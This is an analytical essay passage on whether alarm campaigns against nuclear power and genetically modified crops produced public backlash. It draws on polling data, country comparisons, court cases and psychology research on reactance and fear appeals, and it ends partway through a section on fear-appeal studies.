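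The same problem affects the evidence on the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* (2011) put support for promoting more nuclear power at 39%, down from 47% the previous October. Gallup, which asked about using nuclear energy at all, found 57% in favour a few days before the accident and a similar majority a year later. Some pollsters asked people whether Fukushima had changed their minds. In one poll, reported by Mother Jones (2011), 58% said they were now less supportive of expanding nuclear power, while 24% of existing supporters said they were more supportive. Both figures are weak evidence of a change in opinion, because people could use the question to restate a view they already held.

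Gallup recorded its lowest support for nuclear power in 2016, five years after the last major accident, with 44% in favour and 54% against. Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, attributes the low support to cheap oil and petrol, which made people less worried about energy. Support had been highest, at 62%, in 2010, when oil was becoming more expensive. Critics of the industry's advertisements had pointed out in the 1980s that reactors don't replace much oil, but poll respondents may not distinguish oil from electricity.

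Many people may not have thought much about nuclear power. *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) reviews fifty years of research and was written for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. In one survey it describes, nearly 20% of those who opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more. In another, 56% of respondents thought that nuclear energy was at least a moderate cause of climate change. It is hard to see hostile camps in answers like these, except among the minority who follow the subject closely.

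### The party gap

The early trend studies report opinion for the public as a whole, so they can't show whether the parties moved apart at the height of the warnings. Gallup began regularly asking about nuclear power in 1994, and Republicans have typically favoured it more than Democrats since then. The campaign may therefore have helped create the partisan gap before anyone was measuring it regularly, and the later polls can show only whether the gap kept growing.

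The table gives the shares who favoured using nuclear energy. The figures come from Riffkin's article and from three later reports: Gallup (2019), Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) and, for March 2025, Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | a majority | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
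| 2015 | 51% | 68% | 42% | 26 points |
| 2016 | 44% | 53% | 34% | 19 points |
| 2019 | 49% | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
| 2023 | 55% | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| 2025 | 61% | 74% | 46% | 28 points |

A poll of 1,000 people might include 300 from each party, so chance alone can move the gap by about eight points either way. Most of the changes in the last column could therefore be due to chance. The fall from 2015 to 2016 is more interesting because support dropped in both parties, by 15 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats. De Kirby and Nordhaus found the same pattern from 2008 to 2018. Support in the two parties rose and fell together and the gap stayed much the same, even as Americans were dividing over climate change.

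The partisan gap jumped to 28 points in 2025 because Republican support had risen by 12 points since 2023, while Democratic support was unchanged. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found no such jump a few weeks later. In that survey, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats wanted more plants, a gap of 17 points. Support had grown by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats since 2020, so the gap had widened by only one point.

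Two polls from March 2026 give slightly different pictures of the partisan divide over nuclear power. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, compared with 42% and 32% in 2022. The gap grew from 10 points to 16 because support rose faster among Republicans. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats favoured more emphasis on nuclear power. That 10-point gap was the smallest for any of six energy sources, compared with 59 points for wind.

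Americans' views on nuclear power differ more by sex than by party. In the 2026 Gallup poll, 61% of men and 31% of women wanted more emphasis on it. A 19-point gap between men and women already existed in the mid-1970s, before any of the three accidents. If the anti-nuclear campaign split the public, it did not do so mainly along party lines.

Some division seems to remain, however. Gallup found in 2025 that 29% were strongly in favour of nuclear energy and 15% strongly against, a ratio of about two to one. Bisconti Research (2026), the firm of the industry's former research director, calls polarised opinion on nuclear energy a myth of the past and reports that strong supporters outnumber strong opponents by six to one.

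### Germany and France

The anti-nuclear movement eventually won in Germany and lost in France, so comparing the two countries shows what can follow from each outcome. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper each from Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. After Chernobyl, protests surged in Germany but rose only slightly in France, where the number of participants did not increase significantly. Germans in Saarbrücken demonstrated against the French plant at Cattenom, which nobody was challenging in France. German authorities at Kehl, on the Rhine, forbade children to play on the grass, while French authorities across the bridge declared lettuces very similar to those on the German side harmless.

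Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the contrast to politics rather than radiation. In Germany there was already a campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before Chernobyl. The Social Democrats had opposed the plant since 1984, and in the autumn of 1986 they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Even some prominent Christian Democrats, whose party led the pro-nuclear government, expressed doubts. In France the anti-nuclear movement had dwindled after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party still supported nuclear power.

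They conclude that movements that blocked or slowed reactor construction also had more influence on public opinion and drew more people to later protests. On this view, political success made a movement's warnings more persuasive, whereas the backlash theory would predict that it turned people against them.

The causation could also run the other way, from public opinion to political success. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared 18 countries before Chernobyl and found that how far a movement could cut back a nuclear programme depended on public opinion, conflict among the elite, political institutions, and how achievable the movement's goal was. It seems to have been easier to prevent a country from starting a nuclear programme than to make it abandon one. Austria is an extreme case, where voters stopped the country's first plant from opening in 1978 after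 it had been built. Kolb also notes that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cutbacks at all. Opinion and political success probably reinforced each other, and a comparison of four countries can't show which came first.

A German government of Social Democrats and Greens later agreed with power companies to retire the country's reactors. After Fukushima, a government led by Christian Democrats set a faster timetable, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

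Organised citizen support for nuclear power appeared in both Germany and France. In November 1977, at the height of the German protests, tens of thousands of energy workers gathered in a Dortmund stadium to demand new coal and nuclear plants. They were mobilised through their workplaces, as the American engineers' groups were. The German association Nuklearia was founded in 2013, after the government had decided to close every reactor. Voix du Nucléaire began in France in 2018, when the state was preparing to shut its oldest plant, at Fessenheim. The anti-nuclear movement had won in Germany and lost in France, yet these later groups formed in both countries, which suggests that they were responding to closures more than to the strength of the original campaign.

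### Mothers for Nuclear and the environmentalists who changed sides

The best-known American group, Mothers for Nuclear, also began at a threatened plant. Heather Hoff and Kristin Zaitz, who both worked at Diablo Canyon in California, founded it in 2016. That June the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced plans to close the plant by 2025. Both women have said they were wary of nuclear power until working there changed their minds. In public they talked mainly about clean air, climate change and the world their children would live in. Like the New Hampshire housewives and the off-duty engineers of the 1970s, they could speak as citizens with something at stake, though opponents could still point out that the plant's owner employed them.

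Other new supporters had been environmentalists first. Stewart Brand, founder of the American counterculture guide *Whole Earth Catalog*, argued for nuclear power in a 2009 book, chiefly because of climate change. The 2013 documentary *Pandora's Promise* featured him and several other converts with similar reasons. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe a wider shift among environmental opinion leaders. They write that nearly all of these leaders know that reactors emit no greenhouse gases, and that many reconsidered nuclear power once they saw how much clean energy would be needed to address climate change.

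George Monbiot, a British environmental columnist, comes closer to an example of backlash. Ten days after the tsunami hit Fukushima, he wrote that the accident had persuaded him to support nuclear power. He reasoned that an enormous earthquake and a tsunami had hit an old plant with inadequate safety features, but as far as he knew nobody had yet received a lethal dose of radiation. Two weeks later he accused anti-nuclear campaigners of misleading the public about the dangers of radiation. He was reacting to the warnings, but he also feared that countries would replace their reactors with coal.

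These people's accounts of their own motives are not entirely reliable, because anyone trying to win over environmentalists has good reason to talk about the climate and little reason to mention being annoyed with old allies. But climate change would also explain the timing better than annoyance would. Environmentalists had just as much reason to be annoyed with campaigners in 1985, when few of them changed sides.

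Concern about climate change does not fully explain the wider public's growing support for nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that the Americans most worried about climate change have been the least likely to support nuclear power. Their worry might explain why Democrats have become more favourable since 2020, but it hardly explains why Republicans have too.

### Electricity for data centres

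Another possible cause of growing support is demand for electricity, which is separate from the old arguments about safety. Data centres for AI need a lot of electricity, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have all backed a large expansion of nuclear power. Technology companies have also become interested in restarting closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) links growing support to rising electricity prices, which it attributes partly to data centres.

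Data centres can't have started the recovery in support for nuclear energy. In Gallup's series, support rose by 17 percentage points between 2016 and 2025, and 11 of those points had come by March 2023. The best-known agreements between technology companies and nuclear firms date from 2024, so they could have contributed only to the last 6 points, though they may matter more from now on.

Oil prices also explain the latest rise in support less well than the earlier ones. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy kept growing. By then leaders of both parties were backing it, which gave their supporters less reason to object.

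### How much of the recovery is backlash

Support for nuclear power fell in the late 1970s, when the anti-nuclear movement was at its strongest, and the present recovery began about forty years later. If the movement's warnings had provoked a general backlash, support should have grown while they were loudest, or soon afterwards. The delay doesn't rule out a connection, but many other things could have caused the recovery, and several of them fit the dates better.

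The reasons supporters give don't suggest backlash either. In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center asked people who wanted more nuclear plants to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 40%, was that nuclear power is clean or low-carbon. Another 20% said it was efficient, and 13% said it was safe. Resentment of anti-nuclear campaigners was not among the main reasons. Some of those who called it safe may have been reacting to warnings they thought exaggerated, but they are a small group and could also have noticed that the country's plants had run for decades without another serious accident.

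The recovery could simply mean that the effect of the warnings has worn off. Support should then return towards its old level without going far beyond it, which is roughly what has happened. In 2025 Gallup found 61% in favour and 35% against, or about 1.7 supporters for each opponent. This is slightly below the two to one that Harris found in October 1978, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. In 2026, 40% of adults under 35 wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 44% of those aged 55 and over (Gallup 2026), so the recovery is not simply due to a new generation that never heard the warnings. Younger adults were readier to accept a plant in their own area, though, by 50% to 39%.

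Backlash probably explains little of the change in public opinion, but more of the activity of small groups that defend particular plants. When Pacific Gas and Electric proposed closing Diablo Canyon in 2016, it expected to need less of the plant's output as California turned to renewable energy. But it drew up the plan with several other organisations, including Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s. Mothers for Nuclear, which defended the plant, therefore faced an opponent that the industry's first defenders had also faced. In 2022 California's legislature voted to let the plant run until 2030.

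## Genetically modified crops: campaigns, industry replies and the scientists' defence

Some local people always have a reason to defend a nuclear plant, because they work there or their town depends on its taxes. Genetically modified (GM) crops reached most Europeans as an ingredient in processed food, so few had a similar reason to defend them. Plant scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species. The first to sell widely were soya beans that survive a weedkiller and Bt maize, which produces an insect-killing protein from a soil bacterium. American farmers took them up quickly from 1996, and most Americans ate them for years with little objection. In Europe, campaigners, supermarkets and governments had almost shut the crops out by 1999.

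### The European campaign, 1996 to 1999

Green parties and environmental groups had criticised genetic engineering since the 1980s, with little effect. In France the debate stayed within a small circle until late 1996, according to Bonny's *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (2003). Then the first GM seeds arrived from the US, and a dispute began over whether to authorise Bt maize from the Swiss company Novartis.

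The timing was bad for the seed companies. In March 1996 British ministers had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. France had had its own scandals over asbestos and over blood contaminated with HIV. These scandals did not involve genetic engineering, but Bonny argues that they convinced people that firms and officials sometimes disregard health risks to protect economic or political interests.

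The French opposition began with Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Green party supporters and organic farming groups, then spread to a farmers' union and to critics of globalisation. They handed out leaflets, brought lawsuits, and wrote standard letters for supporters to send to politicians and food companies. They were also early users of automatic mailing lists. The issue rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble, as Bonny points out, so Greenpeace, like the companies, had money at stake.

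Newspapers grew more hostile in the same years. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell (2000) reports in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* that within three days the coverage had moved on to eugenics and designer babies. By February 1999 British papers were running campaigns against "Frankenstein food".

In March 1998 the small British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 all the major British chains had followed. Gaskell writes that they did so mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought the food unsafe. People in his focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating something unsafe for years without being told.

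Governments also restricted GM crops over the same period. Austria and Luxembourg banned the Novartis maize in 1997, although the EU had authorised it. The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. During this de facto moratorium, which lasted until May 2004, farmers in the EU grew almost no GM crops except some Bt maize in Spain.

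It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues found in *Climate change for biotechnology?* (2003) that British optimism about biotechnology fell steadily through the 1990s, so the decline began before the imports. In 1995 researchers at Lancaster University predicted that public acceptance of GM food would eventually become a major problem. They then helped to organise three meetings of regulators, companies and environmental groups. According to the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, which funded the research, they found that none of the three groups had confidence in the regulation of GM organisms. The campaigners therefore had a good deal of existing distrust to work with, but someone still had to file lawsuits and write to supermarkets, and retailers would have had less to fear from customers whom nobody had organised.

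### What happened to public opinion

The best measure of opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, a series of surveys for the European Commission. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell found that most people with a consistent view fell into three groups, which he together called the "decided public". Supporters said GM food was useful, morally acceptable, worth encouraging and not risky. Risk-tolerant supporters gave the same answers, except that they thought it was risky. Opponents said it was risky and was not useful, morally acceptable or worth encouraging.

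| View of GM food in the EU | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | All respondents, 1996 | All respondents, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| None of these | – | – | 48% | 55% |

The usual account of soaring opposition counts only people who had made up their minds. In 1999, 65% of that group were opposed in France, 81% in Greece and 53% in Britain. The 1996 figures usually given for comparison are 46%, 51% and 33%. Some accounts put Britain's 1999 figure at 51%, and Gaskell's figures for Greece add up to only 95%, so one of the Greek figures may be a misprint. Gaskell suggests that support in Greece may have fallen because of an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts.

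Among all respondents, though, the share of opponents rose by only 4 percentage points, while the combined share of the two groups of supporters fell from 32% to 21%. The share with no consistent view rose by 7 points, so much of the movement away from support seems to have ended in uncertainty. If the campaign had provoked a backlash among ordinary Europeans, the share of supporters should have stayed the same or grown.

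In Britain, Gaskell and Allum's team found more optimism and less opposition to farm biotechnology after 1999. A summary of the research in Times Higher Education reported that a small majority supported GM crops, opinion on GM food was evenly split, and three in four people said they were open to persuasion. Opposition lasted longer across the EU. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* reported that a later Eurobarometer found growing support for medical and industrial uses, but continued opposition to farm biotechnology in all but a few countries. By 2010 strong support for GM food had fallen to 5%, according to *Eurobarometer*, an account of that year's survey by the anti-GM group GMWatch.

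### Monsanto's advertisements and the American campaigns

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the American company behind the weedkiller-resistant soya, spent about $5 million on an advertising campaign in Europe, mainly in Britain and France. In the British advertisements, Monsanto told readers they should hear every opinion and gave contact details for its critics. In 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority upheld several complaints that some of the claims were misleading.

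Public opinion kept getting worse. In November 1998 Greenpeace released an internal report that Stanley Greenberg, a pollster working for Monsanto, had written the previous month. It described an "ongoing collapse of public support" for GM food in Britain. Greenberg thought this wider collapse had overwhelmed Monsanto's advertising campaign, although people often cite his report as proof that the campaign backfired. The Eurobarometer figures also suggest that the advertisements had little effect either way. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition grew by 19 points in France and 20 in Britain, but by 30 in Greece, which was not one of Monsanto's main targets. In October 1999 the company's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference by video link that Monsanto had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

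The industry then tried to keep the same thing from happening in America. In April 2000 seven companies, including Monsanto, DuPont and Novartis, launched the Council for Biotechnology Information and planned to spend up to $50 million a year on it. This was establishment mobilisation, like the nuclear industry's advertising council, and the timing makes it fairly clear that the companies were responding to the campaigns against GM crops. Biotech companies also spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the US between 1998 and 2003, probably more per year than AI companies were spending by 2023.

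American opinion moved much less than European opinion. Bonny cites surveys by the International Food Information Council, whose questions mostly described the technology's advantages. The share of Americans who expected to benefit from it fell between 1997 and 2000, most sharply in 1999, then stayed fairly steady. The decline may have stopped because of advertising or because the news from Europe had become less dramatic. These surveys can't show which, because their questions mention the benefits.

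### Proposition 37

The most expensive contest was over Proposition 37, a California ballot measure in November 2012 that would have required labels on most GM food. Its opponents spent about $46 million, including about $8 million from Monsanto and $5 million from DuPont, with much of the rest coming from food companies. Supporters spent about $9 million, much of it from organic food and natural health businesses.

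In September a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. By late October the figures were 44% and 42%, and on election day 51.4% voted no. Most of the advertising ran between the two polls. Opponents used it to argue that labelling would raise grocery bills and invite lawsuits, and that the exemptions were arbitrary. They largely avoided the original warning, as the nuclear industry had in its commercials about foreign oil.

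The money probably mattered, since such a large shift is hard to explain without it. However, support for ballot measures commonly falls as the vote approaches, because undecided people tend to prefer the status quo. Also, voters who rejected the measure over its cost had not become defenders of GM crops.

A similar measure narrowly failed in Washington state the following year. The Grocery Manufacturers Association had given about $11 million to the campaign against it, from a fund that kept its members' names out of public reports. The state's attorney general sued, and in 2022 the association agreed to pay $9 million. By then, labelling campaigners had got part of what they wanted. Vermont had passed a labelling law in 2014, and Congress had replaced it two years later with a weaker national requirement.

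### Scientists and converts

The scientists' defence began in earnest more than ten years after the European campaign. In one early case, protesters announced in May 2012 that they would destroy a publicly funded trial of GM wheat at Rothamsted, a research station north of London. The researchers released a video asking them to come and talk instead, and more than 6,000 people signed a petition organised by Sense About Science, a British charity. Police kept the protesters away from the wheat. The petition was a direct response to the announcement, so the cause is unusually clear, though many of the signatories presumably already supported the scientists.

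On 3 January 2013 the environmental writer Mark Lynas apologised to the Oxford Farming Conference for spending several years ripping up GM crops. He said that he had helped to start the anti-GM movement in the 1990s, a claim some former fellow campaigners disputed. He explained that writing about climate change had taught him to respect scientific evidence, and that he had then found he couldn't defend his views on GM crops. He did not describe his change of mind as a reaction against the campaign's tone.

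Lynas later worked with the Cornell Alliance for Science, which Cornell University started in 2014 with $5.6 million from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. By 2020 the foundation's grants had reached about $22 million. The alliance trained scientists, farmers and journalists, many from Africa and Asia, to speak up for biotechnology. It said it took no money from industry, which addressed part of the legitimacy problem, but critics replied that the Gates Foundation also funded the development of GM crops. The alliance was closest to entrepreneurial mobilisation because it had paid staff and foundation money.

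The scientists' favourite example was Golden Rice, which researchers had engineered to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to drop its opposition to GM crops, and to Golden Rice in particular. Two of the signatories, Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp, had organised it. Greenpeace did not change its position, and answered that nobody was blocking the rice and that it had failed after more than 20 years of research. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover also argued that year that the rice was delayed mainly because it didn't yet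 yield well enough for farmers.

A few supporters of genetically modified crops also took to the streets. The organisers of March Against Monsanto, which began in May 2013, claimed two million participants worldwide on its first day. In 2015 a group of science writers and biologists started March Against Myths About Modification to hold counter-demonstrations at these marches. Small groups turned up in several American cities with home-made signs, though they never drew nearly as many people as the marches they opposed. They fit the definition of a counter-movement almost perfectly, since they named themselves after the event they opposed and demonstrated on the same day.

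### What the strongest opponents know

Many scientists assumed that opponents would accept the technology once they understood it. Philip Fernbach, Nicholas Light and colleagues examined that idea in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019). They asked a nationally representative sample of 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food, how concerned they were about it and how well they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false test on science and genetics.

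The more extreme people's opposition was, the lower they scored on the test and the better they thought they understood GM food. Moderates who rated their understanding highly tended to do better on the test, but the most extreme opponents who did so tended to do worse. The researchers found similar results in samples from the US, France and Germany, bringing the total to more than 2,000 people, and when they asked about gene therapy. They did not find the pattern for climate change, perhaps because Americans' views on the climate depend so much on political party.

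If this is right, it helps to explain why informative advertising did so little, because people who feel they already understand a subject have little reason to read about it. But the test covered science and genetics generally, so someone could fail it and still know a great deal about seed patents or weedkiller use, which many opponents object to. More than 90% of the first sample expressed some opposition, so the study mostly compared strong opponents with mild ones. A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether campaigners made people overconfident or whether overconfident people were drawn to the campaign. A larger study by Light, Fernbach and colleagues in 2022 found the same overconfidence among people who rejected the scientific consensus on several other subjects, which makes it less likely that the anti-GM campaign caused it.

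### No party gap in America

GM food is evidence against the idea that alarm campaigns naturally divide the parties. In 2016 Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. The gap between the parties on nuclear power has mostly been around 20 points. Scientists and the public did disagree about GM food, however. In an earlier Pew survey, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public said it was safe to eat.

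Public concern rose without political parties encouraging it. The share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health grew from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, after the labelling campaigns and several years of the scientists' defence. The defence evidently hadn't won over the public, though nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

The vote on Proposition 37 looked somewhat more partisan. San Francisco and many liberal coastal counties supported labels, while the conservative Central Valley opposed them. California also grows much of its food there, so the pattern may reflect farming interests as much as ideology. People can also want labels without thinking the food is dangerous. In the 2001 Eurobarometer, 95% of Europeans wanted the right to choose, but only 56% thought GM food was dangerous.

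### Why the crops had so few defenders

For several years the industry had much more money than its opponents, and most scientists agreed with it about safety. It still found few members of the public who would campaign for its products.

One reason was that many Europeans distrusted the biotech industry, which put Monsanto's advertisements at a disadvantage whatever their content. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, 38% of Europeans disagreed that companies developing biotech products were doing a good job for society, and 30% agreed. In France the figures were 51% and 25%. Consumer groups, doctors, environmentalists and the media were all rated more highly.

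A more common explanation is that the crops offered consumers no visible benefit. Farmers got easier weed control or fewer insects and companies got seed sales, but shoppers got the same food as before. Gaskell called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods and thought the lack of apparent benefits might even have made the risks seem worse. The medical results support him. In 1999 only 13% of the decided public opposed using genetic engineering to make medicines, compared with 53% for food, although many supporters of the medicines also thought them risky.

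These figures don't prove the point, because people who dislike a technology for other reasons will also tend to call it useless. A product that did offer shoppers a benefit makes a better test. In February 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in Britain, clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than ordinary purée. It sold well at first, and customers had bought about 1.8 million tins by the time it disappeared from the shelves in 1999. The visible benefit was enough to make people buy a GM food, at least before the campaign was at its height, but not enough to make anybody campaign to keep it. Shoppers won't campaign for a product because it saves them a few pence, whereas an engineer whose career depends on reactors might campaign for nuclear power.

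American shoppers benefited no more from the first GM crops than Europeans did, but most of them went on eating GM food. The lack of benefits can therefore explain why neither continent produced many defenders, but not why Europe produced so many more opponents. BSE, the supermarkets and the campaign explain that difference better.

Golden Rice was supposed to remove this weakness, because the person who eats it gets the benefit. The industry featured it in its American advertising around 2000, many years before farmers could grow it, and the journalist Michael Pollan asked in *The Great Yellow Hype* (2001) whether the rice's real purpose was to win an argument. The people it was meant to help were mostly poor children in Asia, who couldn't organise and had never tasted it. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen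 Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), willingness to eat the rice was most strongly linked to reliable information and confidence that it would be on sale. ISAAA promotes biotech crops, but the finding is plausible, because people don't become attached to a product they can't buy.

### Gene editing in Europe

The EU has loosened its rules for some newer methods. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes two categories. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants like conventional ones. Plants with more complex changes fall into NGT-2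 and remain under the existing GM rules on risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

The text still reflects the old campaign. At the Parliament's request, plants can't qualify as NGT-1 if they are engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits Europeans were arguing about in 1996. National governments may still ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category. Bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, though organic groups complain that consumers won't get enough information.

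Organised support for the law came mainly from business. Euroseeds, which represents seed companies, issued a statement of approval with signatories from 30 farming and food organisations. The organic movement opposed the law, partly because it fears that patents will give a few corporations control over seeds. Nearly thirty years after the first imports, the two sides still look much the same, with trade associations on one and environmental and organic groups on the other.

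England went further and faster, but in July 2026 the High Court found that the government had acted unlawfully in making its gene-editing regulations, according to The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*. Officials had repeatedly misadvised the minister about his legal powers, so he hadn't properly considered options such as stronger labelling. The campaign group Beyond GM brought the case with two organic farmers and a consumer. Beyond GM's director, Pat Thomas, used to edit The Ecologist, which may have influenced the magazine's coverage.

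### Golden Rice in court

The Philippine Supreme Court had already reversed itself on GM crops once. It stopped field tests, cultivation and imports in December 2015, then overturned that decision the following July, as Corpuz reported in *Philippine Supreme Court Reverses Decision* (2016). In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop it, notes that regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the US had already judged it safe.

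In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmer-scientist network MASIPAG and other petitioners asked the Supreme Court to stop the rice and an insect-resistant Bt eggplant. They sought a writ of kalikasan, which protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023, according to IFOAM's *The Philippines Supreme Court Issues a Writ to Stop Commercial Propagation*, and the case went to the Court of Appeals. A year later that court revoked the permits for both crops. It held that conflicting scientific views and uncertainty about the risks justified stopping them until government agencies submitted proof of safety, though it did not find that either crop was harmful. In August 2024 it amended the decision but kept the ban on both crops, the Inquirer reported.

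PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The case was still under review in December 2025 and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The judges had evidently given more weight to unresolved doubt than to the Nobel laureates' letter.

The ban did not apply to GM maize, which farmers in the Philippines grew on about 741,000 hectares by early 2025, up from fewer than 11,000 when they began more than twenty years earlier. One difference between the two crops is that many farmers already depended on the maize and would have lost money if it were banned, while nobody was yet making a living from Golden Rice.

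The crops' supporters have since concentrated on judges. In September 2025, with the appeal pending, ISAAA and the seed company Bayer held a workshop for more than 100 people from the courts, universities and regulatory agencies. A year later ISAAA and the trade association CropLife Philippines held a two-day event for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, with a visit to a seed plant. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes the aim as helping courts evaluate complex biotechnology cases. In Useem and Zald's terms this is a pressure group's work, because it targets a few officials and needs no public following.

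The same process is now starting with a second nutritious rice, a GM variety with extra iron and zinc that regulators approved in April 2026. It is meant to reduce anaemia and stunted growth in children. By June MASIPAG was calling for its suspension, arguing that the safety checks were weak and that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*. The rice still needed varietal registration before farmers could plant it.

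## How people react to alarming messages and disruptive protest

Critics of alarm campaigns often say that campaigners antagonise more people than they persuade, as Monsanto's chief executive concluded in 1999 that his own company had probably done. They claim that somebody with no strong opinion who hears a frightening message, or sits in traffic behind a protest, ends up more favourable to the technology. Because this claim is about individuals, psychologists can test it by randomly assigning who receives the message. The evidence about cause is therefore better here than for the history of nuclear power or GM crops. But many of the experiments concern smoking, vaccines or climate change, and most measure people's reactions within minutes.

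### Why a warning might repel people

Reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure on one's freedom to choose. Ten years later, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs in university lavatories asking people not to write on the walls, and the sternest signs attracted the most graffiti. If reactance turns people against alarm campaigns, the wording and the demand should matter more than the audience's politics. An order to stop using a product should provoke more resistance than a description of the same danger. Resistance should also be stronger when people would have to give up something they already use. A ban on chatbots, which many people have on their phones, should therefore provoke more resistance than a ban on nuclear reactors, which hardly anyone has ever felt free to choose.

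A warning can also threaten a person's beliefs about how the world works or ought to work. Someone who thinks governments interfere too much may resist evidence of a danger because the obvious remedy is more regulation. If so, the warning should repel some people and attract others, widening the gap between them, and a more acceptable remedy should narrow it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, gave Americans a scientific forecast of rising temperatures along with one of two proposed solutions. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was regulation and 55% when it was free-market technology.

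Or people may dislike the messenger rather than the message. If so, the same words should work better coming from someone else, and a campaign could become unpopular without changing anyone's view of the danger. Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013), in *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, found that people saw typical environmentalists and feminists as militant and eccentric, and were less willing to adopt behaviour that such activists promoted.

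These explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is reactance, the campaigner should soften the demand. If the proposed solution threatens people's worldview, the campaigner should change the solution, and if people dislike the campaigner, someone else should be the spokesperson. It is often hard to tell which explanation applies, because a real campaign usually keeps the same demand, solution and spokesperson for years.

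### Fear appeals

Public health campaigners have argued about frightening messages for decades. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American charity, considers them ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The belief that they backfire owes a lot to a 1953 experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who gave American high-school students lectures on dental hygiene. The mildest lecture improved the students' reported habits most, by a net 36%, compared with 8% for the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: not paying attention, becoming aggressive towards the communicator, and avoiding or playing down the threat. Even so, students who heard the frightening lecture did no worse than those who heard no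 lecture on dental hygiene, so it had not made them less likely to follow the advice.

The most thorough test, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined the results of such experiments across 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a message meant to arouse fear with people who received a less frightening message or none. The outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour, scored so that a positive number meant movement in the direction the message recommended.

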